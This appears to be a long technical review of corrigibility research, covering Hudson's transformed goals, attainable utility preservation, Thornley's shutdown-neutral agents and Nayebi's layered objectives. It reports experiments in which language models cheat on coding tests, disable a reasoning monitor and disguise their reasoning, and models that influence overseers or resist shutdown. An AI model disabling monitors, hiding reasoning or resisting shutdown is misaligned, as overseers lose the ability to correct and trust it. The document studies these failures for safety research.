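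The transformation makes the agent accept only designated updates, and it may resist any others. Hudson considers this desirable, since an agent that didn't care who changed its goal would be easy for an attacker to take over. But this means the designers have to think of every channel they might need. Hudson's suggestions include several buttons, a switch that goes off when someone tampers with any of them, a spoken code phrase, a time limit, and a trigger for when the agent predicts more than a certain number of deaths within the hour.

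### Who makes the estimates

Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a realistic environment, so Hudson proposes training a neural network with two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts what each action would achieve if the agent refused updates. Because the two share most of the network, Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's own beliefs. A large enough error in those predictions would undo the result. For example, if the critic's estimate for the direct route were 8.5 instead of 10, the agent would press the button.

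To learn what happens after a refusal, the agent has to refuse sometimes. Hudson proposes that during training even the accepting actions should refuse with some probability, which is gradually reduced. When no request arrives, refusing and accepting lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both from either. A commenter on Hudson's post objected that the method requires many learning steps with an agent that isn't yet corrigible, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a model that already understands the world well would need fewer steps, and that the difficulty applies to training any advanced agent.

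Rewarding the critic for accuracy could also give it an incentive to steer the actor towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson addresses this by having two critics compete, so that neither gains from influencing the actor's choice.

The actor has no incentive to tamper with the critic, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The reward is therefore fixed before the actor can change the critic or its own goal. Hudson proves that, as long as this timing stays the same, there is still no incentive to tamper if training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value high scores instead of what those scores are meant to measure.

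All of this assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The same commenter pointed out that language models can choose to reason in other ways, and that reinforcement learning adjusts a whole policy instead of judging single decisions. Hudson expects training to favour causal reasoning and would train for it explicitly if necessary, but isn't confident that this would be robust. The post lists this assumption as one of the work's two biggest limitations, along with the lack of a strict definition of creating a new agent.

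### Successors

The basic transformation doesn't solve the heavy machinery problem. An agent that refuses all updates has no use for a routine that halts its machines, so it leaves the routine out if writing it takes any effort.

Hudson's extension has two parts. The first gives the agent the right to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, every agent those create, and so on. An update to any of them then requires the consent of all its predecessors that are still running. Without this right, an uncorrectable assistant might be worth 10 under the original goal and a correctable one 6, because people might change what the correctable one does. With the right to refuse, both are worth 10, and the bonus again makes the agent accept the updates.

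The second part deals with any disadvantage of building a correctable assistant. The agent's penalty for building an uncorrectable one is larger than the difference between the best and worst action-values. If values range from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 is enough. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is corrigible and passes this property on, and that it has no further effect on performance.

The proof assumes we have a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. For now, Hudson would approximate that list with the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That wouldn't cover the heavy machinery, unless a program that controls a crane counts as an agent. Hudson is also open to treating successors as a separate problem, because designers also don't want a corrigible agent to start a nuclear war and might prefer one general solution for all irreversible actions.

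### Interruptions and consequences

People may want to stop an agent in the middle of an action as well as between actions. Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if the possibility of such an override doesn't affect the agent's choices. The transformed goal has this property. Hudson proves that only goals that don't depend on consequences can have it when the agent has enough actions to choose from.

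A robot that cares only about its present action and gets its reward when it delivers a parcel doesn't mind being shut down after the delivery. But if a supervisor can stop it in one corridor, it has a reason to take another corridor without a supervisor. Its best route may change if the supervisor loses the power to stop it, so its goal isn't interruptible. The robot can be neutral between the corridors only if its reward doesn't depend on whether the parcel arrives.

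The richness condition ensures that a choice of this kind is always available. It requires every action to have an alternative that leads to nearly the same results when uninterrupted, but whose chance of being interrupted is greater than the total difference between those results.

"Ignoring consequences" here means only that the reward can't depend on what actually happens after the choice. It can still depend on what the critic predicted would happen if the agent refused. A transformed paperclip maximiser still picks the actions it expects to lead to the most paperclips. This is a more precise version of Holtman's reply to TurnTrout that corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods, not outcomes.

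### Is this still reward maximisation?

The transformed agent maximises a reward that, in any one environment, depends only on the state and the action. Under this reward, the policy that accepts updates is strictly better than the one that refuses them. The designers are rewarding the right action, but they don't have to know what it is in every state, because the critic computes it from the original goal.

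But the reward now depends on how the environment works. If the detour to the button becomes longer, pressing it earns less, even though the goal hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate would call such a reward modal. Hudson constructs a new reward for each environment, so the impossibility result for a single reward function across a whole class of environments doesn't rule out this approach.

A comparison with *potential shaping*, a standard technique, shows how much the transformation changes. In potential shaping, the designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Over a run, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state. With no discounting and successive potentials of 4, 7 and 0, the additions are +3 and −7, which total −4, and any other route from the same start to the end also gives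 −4. The optimal policies therefore stay the same in any environment, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without assumptions about the environment and the original reward.

Shaping can speed up learning, but it can't make an incorrigible agent corrigible. The potential of any state that ends the run has to be zero, so a designer who gives shutdown a potential of 5 is adding a reward for shutting down, not shaping the existing one.

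Part of Hudson's construction amounts to shaping. If the potential of a state is the most the agent can expect from there under G, the expected shaped reward for an action is its action-value minus that maximum. In the gridworld, going direct and refusing gets 0, pressing the button gets −1, and going direct and accepting gets −5. With these rewards, an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the same choices as one that plans the whole run, including the choice to refuse. Hudson then replaces the −5 with 0 + δ. This changes which policy is optimal, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The corrigible policy is now optimal for the new goal, but it is still suboptimal under the original goal, where it earns 5 when the agent could have had 10.

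### Two gridworlds and a coding test

Hudson's first experiment put a neural network in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, each of which worked 90% of the time and had its own disabling button. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent could refuse its requests. The intended behaviour was to disable the other tile and accept shutdown from this one. Hudson compared the transformation with four alternatives, training each 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the results were:

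| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Original goal | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The tile worked only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When the designated tile was off, the transformed agent always reached its goal. The last row shows the effect of the right to refuse, since agents without it usually disabled the tile.

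The agent with the large reward seldom accepted shutdown requests, although accepting was clearly its best choice: it got 128 for shutting down on request and 32 for reaching the goal. All five agents had started with practice runs in which they refused every request, and this one evidently never learned that accepting earned more reward. The comparison therefore reflects how easily agents learn the behaviour each reward encourages, as well as what that behaviour is.

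In the second experiment, an agent earned 1 for every fruit it picked. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Where 40% of the squares held fruit, the transformed agent accepted the update in 98% of runs, compared with 5% for the agent with the original goal. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking about 0.5 per run, compared with 8 for the agent with the original goal. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful (96% against 98%), but less well where it was scarce (74% against 95%).

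In the third experiment, Hudson gave 64 coding tasks to each of three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo). A program could pass the tests only by cheating, and Hudson told the models this. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, monitored their reasoning, and the prompt warned that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. In one version, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they could switch the monitor off. In another, they could still switch it off but had a transformed goal.

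| Model | Disabled the monitor, original goal | Disabled it, transformed goal | Cheated, original goal | Cheated, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| Average | 73.4% | 1.0% | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The models kept cheating, as the original goal required, but almost entirely stopped disabling the monitor. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1%. The monitor caught nearly all the cheating in every version.

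The transformed goal in this test was a sentence in the prompt instructing the models to think and write as though they were going to disable the monitor, but not to disable it. A model that simply follows instructions would produce the same figures. The test shows that these models can follow a goal of this form while still pursuing the task, but none of them was trained on the transformed reward. Hudson expects that such training would make the behaviour more robust, and leaves that experiment to future work.

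## Limiting or layering what the agent compares

Hudson's reward depends on how the environment works as well as on what the agent does. So does the reward in attainable utility preservation, an older design that Alex Turner developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. This design does not require the agent to have a right to refuse corrections. The agent receives its ordinary reward, minus a penalty whenever it changes what it would be able to achieve.

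### A penalty for changed abilities

The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't be anything they want done. For each goal, the agent estimates the most it could get after the action it is considering, and the most it could get after doing nothing. The penalty is the average gap between the two, and gains in ability count as much as losses:

penalty(a) = average over goals *i* of | V_i(after a) − V_i(after doing nothing) |

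The agent maximises its reward minus *w* times this penalty, where the designers choose the weight *w*.

In Turner's environment with the places A, B and C, let the auxiliary goals be reaching A, reaching B and reaching C, each worth 1. A corrected agent is stuck in one place, so it can achieve only one of these goals, while an uncorrected agent can achieve all three.

| What the humans would do by default | Within reach by default | What the agent does instead | Within reach then | Penalty |
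|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send it to A | A | disables the mechanism | A, B, C | 2/3 |
| Send it to C | C | disables the mechanism | A, B, C | 2/3 |
| Send it to C | C | talks them into A | A | 2/3 |
| Leave it alone | A, B, C | induces a correction to A | A | 2/3 |

With the usual rewards of 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B, interference can gain the agent at most 2 points, so any *w* above 3 deters it in every row. No fixed reward for final states could do this. The penalty measures the distance from what would have happened anyway, so it changes if the humans change their plan from A to C. Turner thought this was the important part, because what people would do if the agent kept still is information about what they want, and the formula includes that information from the environment.

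He still considered the method only a partial answer, because it works mainly when shutdown is imminent. In his gridworld, for example, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it walks over a tile that disables the off switch. If it does nothing, it loses every ability, so it receives a large penalty for disabling the switch.

People usually shut down a machine because it has done something alarming, and seldom when it is idle. If the agent compares its situation with having done nothing since the start, its default is therefore to be left running, and the formula penalises it for being shut down. If it compares each action with doing nothing from now on, it will accept shutdown once somebody is walking towards the switch. But a week earlier, when nobody plans to shut it down, disabling the switch hardly changes what the agent can achieve, so the penalty is close to zero.

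The example also relies on corrected agents being stuck. If a correction gives the agent a new goal but leaves it as capable as before, an estimate of its abilities might not change. The penalty also applies to the work itself, so at a weight of 3, any useful step that puts two of the three goals out of reach has to earn more than 2 points to be worth taking.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

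By Thornley's theorem, an agent that doesn't mind tampering in itself will leave its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. An agent that can compare every pair of histories, as the completeness axiom requires, rarely meets that condition, so Thornley drops the axiom.

In Thornley's example, someone can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream. They still can't choose when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. This person has a *preferential gap* between pistachio and mint, which can remain after a small improvement to either flavour. If they were indifferent, any improvement to one flavour would make them prefer it.

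A POST agent (short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories") has preferences among many histories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps. It has none between histories of different lengths, and improving one of the histories doesn't create a preference. It lacks a preference in all 36 pairings of a short run with a long one, while the agent that looked for facts could lack one in at most six.

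Preference is defined here by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This raises the concern that an agent that picks at random between a short run and a long one might also pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between a certain short run and a certain long one, because every option carries some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late, and the agent can only change those probabilities.

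Thornley argues that it won't pay to shift them. Imagine that the ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and that you have no preference between any of the flavours on it. You would have no reason to bribe the owner to bias the wheel. An agent with this attitude to the length of its run is *neutral*, and a calculation with paperclips shows the effect:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
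|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Whether shutdown comes early or late, allowing it gives one more paperclip than resisting. Resisting would give up a paperclip only to change the odds of early and late shutdown, so the neutral agent doesn't resist.

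This leaves open what the agent does when one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Across the two lengths, taking the $1 totals 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. That person would still make plans but wouldn't bother trying to live longer.

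The agent isn't careful about staying in operation either. Say it can steal $2, which makes shutdown almost certain, or work for $1, which makes shutdown unlikely. In either case, it can earn another $100 if it isn't shut down. The agent steals, because it adds its total with shutdown to its total without, and 2 + 102 is more than 1 + 101. Thornley accepts this because people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

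### Where neutral agents still resist

The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley discusses some exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Designers can guard against such accidents by installing several buttons. An agent might also build other agents. If it copies itself, the copies will be neutral too, and Thornley thinks that making a capable non-neutral agent would require a training process that people could notice.

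Another exception is more awkward, because the length of a run can be evidence about the agent's situation. Suppose there is an even chance that the paperclip agent's machine is broken. If it is broken, the agent makes nothing, and shutdown is equally likely to come early or late whatever the agent does. If the machine works, the numbers are the same as before.

| | Expected paperclips if early | Expected paperclips if late | Total |
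|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Resist | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Now the agent resists, even though it would have allowed shutdown if it had known the machine worked, and wouldn't have cared if it had known the machine was broken. This happens because once the agent has resisted, a late shutdown is good evidence that the machine works. The compensation formula had the same fault in the coin-toss example, where an unpressed button was evidence of heads. The agent's reversal also breaks the independence axiom, so the agent isn't VNM-coherent even among options it can fully compare.

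Thornley expects little trouble from a related case, in which surviving after resistance is evidence that the agent is powerful. Surviving *without* resistance would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are happy to let the agent carry on. An agent looking for evidence of its own power would also resist as feebly as possible, because success would then be stronger evidence. And the agent becomes less uncertain about such things as it learns. The argument about feeble resistance doesn't apply to the broken machine, where a late shutdown is good news only if the resistance works.

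### Can one exploit an agent with gaps?

The standard argument for completeness is that other people can exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps, leaving it worse off. Suppose a POST agent starts with a long run worth three coins. Someone offers to swap it for a short run worth one coin. The agent has no preference between them and may accept. The same person then offers a long run worth two coins for the short run, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with two coins when it could have kept three. This can happen even if it knew about both offers from the beginning. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended arguments of this kind, called *money pumps*, for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though the arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

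Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the three-coin run, it would refuse the two-coin run and keep the short one. It never has to act against a preference, as long as its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses to them.

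Gustafsson objects that policies like this make an agent's choice depend on what it has already turned down, when a rational agent should care only about what lies ahead. Thornley replies that a designer can ignore the objection because what matters is whether an agent can stick to a plan, and it plainly can.

That seems enough to answer the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences, but it creates two problems. At the second offer, the agent now reliably chooses a short run over a long one, which is a preference between lengths by Thornley's own definition. The agent also has to remember what it turned down. Neither problem necessarily matters much in practice. If Thornley is right that every real choice leaves every length possible, the stronger rule gives the agent complete preferences over those choices, and nobody can build this money pump from them.

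### Training with repeated runs

The usual way of training an agent by reward pushes it towards one best action in each state, which is the opposite of what Thornley wants. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a reward that makes random choice optimal. The agent plays the same small world many times without being able to remember its earlier runs, and earns less for a length that it has already chosen often. If it collects coins worth *c* in run number *i*, it gets

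λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that collects everything it can earns 1 in its first run. In the second it earns 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last, so the best it can do is choose each with equal probability. Over 32 runs, an agent that does this earns about 32.7, while one that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible at each.

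They measure the two properties separately. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the lengths that the agent's policy produces:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (expected coins at that length) / (most coins possible at that length)

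Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent can collect one coin in a two-step run or two coins in a five-step run.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses, then collects both coins | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Presses nine times in ten, collects all it can | 0.47 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Presses half the time, collects all it can | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
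| Presses half the time, but misses a coin in the long run | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in one gridworld with three coins and a button that extended the run from four steps to eight. After 131,072 runs, agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents with an ordinary reward. Both kinds learned to collect coins about equally fast. Designers don't need to know *m* exactly. When Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one length's coin from a tenth to ten times that of the other's, Neutrality stayed above 0.5.

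Testing whether the habit carries over to new situations takes more than one gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds. They tested the networks on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training world.

| Training | Usefulness on new worlds | Neutrality on new worlds |
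|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training worlds and worse on new ones, so the team suspects that acting at random kept the other agents from memorising the training worlds. The team also described the gridworld in a multiple-choice question and fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 versions of it. On 1,000 new versions, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never picked a run that wasted a coin.

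These tests don't let the agent accept a loss to change the odds of shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters. Cullen and colleagues therefore also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so reduced oversight and raised the expected reward, but lowered the reward for a run of any given length. The model influenced the overseer 47% of the time after training with the new reward, and 91% after training with the ordinary one. The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a setting that differs from their training and lets them accept a loss to influence the time of shutdown. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for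 Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama.

A neutral agent would never give anything up to change the odds of getting one trajectory length over another, so the target rate was zero. By Thornley's argument, an agent trained to choose at random between lengths will refuse such trades, because it would be foolish to choose at random and also give something up for better odds. These models seem to have learned this only in part. A model that still accepts the trade three times in ten might be carrying over its habit of choosing at random into a situation where that habit does harm.

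### What a neutral agent gives up

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying tax. The person reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases they will be better off if they have kept the money, but ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can with whatever time it gets and ignores that it could get more.

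Thorstad uses the world with runs of two and five steps to show how much an agent can lose this way. If the long run holds 100 coins instead of two, an agent that always presses the button collects 100. The neutral agent still presses it only half the time, at random, and averages 50.5. Its Usefulness is still 1, the maximum, because the score is calculated without comparing runs of different lengths. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long run. Thorstad thinks people have accepted such losses because they were too quick to believe that ordinary agents would resist shutdown.

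Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They rely on Thornley's argument that an agent deployed in the real world would follow the stronger rule, invest for the long term and lose little. This answers part of the objection. The neutral agent doesn't neglect long projects, and since only a shutdown signal counts as the end of a run, it can still take care not to get hit by a car. It does give up the gain from postponing shutdown, which is the gain designers worried an agent would pursue. But the loss is real when people would have wanted the agent to keep itself running, and the agent can't tell those cases from others.

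Hudson objects that Thornley's stronger rule counts a tiny chance of surviving shutdown as much as a large one. Suppose someone has pressed the button and shutdown fails one time in a million. The agent has one step left, in which it can either bring its machines to a safe halt, which is worth 1 if it shuts down now, or prepare the next job, which is worth 3 if it survives. The totals are 1 and 3, so it prepares the next job and leaves the machines running.

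Designers can choose how much weight each length gets. According to Thornley, this lets them make the agent act as if it believed any given probability distribution over lengths. But the distribution is then fixed, so weights that make sense on an ordinary day, when the agent will almost certainly still be running at the next step, are wrong once someone has pressed the button. The designers could instead train the agent to care little about work done after a shutdown request. But that would be a specific preference about shutdown, and Thornley hoped to avoid such preferences because they are hard to instil reliably.

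### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-Seeking AI*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, goes to the other extreme. As Thornley and colleagues describe the proposal, the agent's goal is to get itself shut down, and it does useful work only as a means to that goal. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter described an earlier agent of this general kind that had no work to do first. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls that agent "suicidal" because it seeks shutdown immediately if it can.

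Such an agent has no reason to resist the button, so the designers don't have to balance anything or worry about gaps. If it escapes control, it presumably switches itself off. But it doesn't meet the requirement not to cause shutdown. It may misbehave on purpose so that people press the button, which Soares and colleagues feared an agent that gained from shutdown might do. Thornley and colleagues add that it might do serious harm while trying to make sure nobody can ever turn it back on. A neutral agent has neither motive, because it wouldn't give anything up to make its run shorter or longer.

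### Five objectives in order

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University leaves the lengths of runs alone and adds objectives above the task. The setting is a single round of Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in which the agent can now also send a message. Its utility is a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are one choice that works if the task is worth between −10 and 10:

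| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking first, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off | 314 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 203 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 202 |
| Low impact | minus a penalty between 0 and 1 for changed abilities | 201 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

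The fourth score is attainable utility preservation, adapted to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order, *B* is the most the task can be worth, and *c* is the smallest penalty above zero that the fourth score can give, then the weights must decrease down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

(In the example, *c* is 0.1.) Nayebi's Theorem 1 is that, under these conditions, every optimal policy asks first, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task as well as it can within those limits.

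The proof calculates the most an agent could gain by misbehaving. Asking instead of acting raises the agent's deference score by 2, which adds 628 to its total score. The agent could lose at most 404 on truthfulness, 201 on impact and 20 on the task, or 625 in all. Asking therefore scores higher whatever the agent believes and however unreliable the human is, whereas the off-switch game needed a human who seldom made mistakes.

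It works because the designers have specified the right action, as in the construction that gives a reward of 1 for each correct step. This is easy here because asking is the corrigible move in every situation in the game. But the agent then asks even when it shouldn't. In the legacy code example, always asking was worth 1 on average, while the best pair of policies was worth 7/4.

Truthfulness doesn't rule out persuasion either. Among the true, low-impact messages available, the agent sends the one with the best expected task score, given how the human will respond. Suppose it wants to install an update that speeds up a server but deletes the backups, and its task score counts only speed. It can truthfully mention the speed and leave out the backups. Unless the impact penalty happens to distinguish this message from one that also mentions the backups, the agent will choose the one that gets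 the human to approve the update.

Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent. If a plan is worth −2 to the human, switching off is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. The human ends up no worse than neutral if they shut the agent down whenever that is better (Carey and Everitt's "vigilance") and shutdown is harmless on average (their "caution").

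In practice the agent would have to learn the five scores, and would make errors. The probability that it acts without asking, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most the total error multiplied by a constant, which depends on the margin by which the weights meet the conditions. The weights in the table meet them by a small margin, which makes the constant about 10, so a total error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to about one in ten. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit.

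### More than one round

Extending the result to many rounds is harder. An agent that plans ahead might defer less now for the sake of later rounds, and the deference score itself can give it a reason to do so. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that an agent earns nothing for deference once it is off. If it asks now, the human will say no and shut it down for good, so it collects only 314. If it acts without asking and thereby escapes shutdown, it forgoes 314 now but earns 314 for asking in every later round, which has a total discounted value of 2,826. Hudson's transformed agent avoided this problem by giving no weight to later rewards.

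Nayebi's Theorem 3 covers many rounds, and also agents that create subagents, as long as the subagents inherit the same five objectives. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward possible in one round. The paper says that for γ of 1/2 or more, raising the top weight can't achieve this, and that designers would have to clip the rewards as well. Together, the three conditions are stricter than that and require γ to be below 1/9. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while the largest reward, as the theorem counts it, is more than 4α₄ because three other weights exceed α₄. The theorem can therefore apply only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1. An agent with γ that low has an expected lifetime barely longer than one step. An agent with a higher γ might still be corrigible, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

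None of this protects an agent whose objectives an attacker has overwritten. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This is because one could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether every program will finish. But it is feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

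### Five scores or one

Nayebi introduces the five objectives to avoid the impossibility result for a single reward. In the environments that result covers, the agent avoids switching itself off whenever continuing has any positive value, and it takes the action that replaces its reward with a much larger constant. Some states that people regard as catastrophic also carry a positive reward, so someone designing a bad environment can place a still larger reward after those states, and the agent will pass through them to reach it.

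But a sum of five scores with fixed weights is a single number. The agent in Theorem 1 maximises the expected value of one utility function over histories, so it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. A truly lexicographic ordering would violate the continuity axiom. The weighted sum doesn't, because a gain on a lower objective can outweigh a small enough risk of loss on a higher one. With the weights above, the agent would accept a 3% risk of acting without asking in return for raising its task score from −10 to 10. This trade never arises in the game, since the agent can always ask first.

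The two results describe different environments, so they don't show that five scores can do something a single score can't. Theorem 1 is about a game with no action that rewrites the agent's reward. If the game includes one, the impossibility proof applies to the weighted sum as it would to any other reward. The most this agent can earn in a round is 314 + 202 + 10 = 526, so with γ at 0.9, honest work is worth at most 5,260 in total. If rewriting fixes the reward at 1,100 a round for ever, the agent might lose as much as 930 in the round when it rewrites, but the later rounds are worth 9,900.

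## Checking whether the results apply to trained systems

In the impossibility proof, the agent replaces its reward with a larger constant because it is trying to maximise its reward. A trained agent may not be trying to do that. In May 2023, TurnTrout added a note to his post with the places A, B and C, which he had published eighteen months earlier. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and wrote that reward functions aren't goals and that real policies aren't optimal. He also expected the post to harm people's intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

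### What reward does in training

In a typical training method, a network tries some actions, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. The reward determines the size and direction of each adjustment. The network doesn't have to observe the reward, and there may be no reward once training ends.

Which actions a network tries during training can change the outcome in TurnTrout's environment. With the usual rewards of 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B, the optimal policy disables the correction mechanism if the humans always correct the agent to C. But a network that never tries disabling the mechanism during training never receives the 3, so nothing makes that action more likely and the network goes on accepting corrections. A network that tries it early will probably learn to use it, even though the reward function is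 the same. Conversely, some of Hudson's gridworld agents seldom learned to accept shutdown despite a large reward for it.

A proof that a policy is optimal, whether the policy is corrigible or involves sabotage, doesn't show that a trained system will follow it. The proofs can still apply to a system that competently pursues goals of its own, if those goals replace the training reward in the proof. The conclusions then depend on which goals, if any, training produces.

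### Counting without optimal agents

In the note, TurnTrout recommends a later paper that drops the assumption of optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a function that takes some settings, such as the reward for each state, and produces behaviour. Training is *retargetable* if rearranging the settings can move the behaviour from one set of outcomes to another. The counting argument from the Pac-Man example works for a retargetable process whether or not it finds the best policy. They apply it to a rule that takes a number from one to six and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is one. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A rule that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

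Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, whatever reward the designers give for keys, swords and other items, so they can't retarget it to the other rooms. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, but leave if the designers swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since a useful training method must be able to teach many different tasks. If so, the tendency to stay alive would get stronger as methods improve.

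They label part of this as speculation, including the idea that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals. The result also covers *most* settings of the reward, but designers choose theirs deliberately and then watch how the agent behaves.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow for this by counting only the goals that fit the training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as its own reward function. A goal is *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. Several goals can be training-compatible at once. In the game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the far end of the level during training, the agent may learn to get the coin or just to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to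 the end.

Suppose the agent can choose to shut down in a situation it never met in training. Shutting down leads to an unfamiliar state where it collects a reward once. Its other actions lead to other unfamiliar states, some of them *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. For any training-compatible goal that makes shutting down optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state produces a goal that makes the agent avoid shutdown. The new goal fits the training as well as the old one because the agent visited neither state in training.

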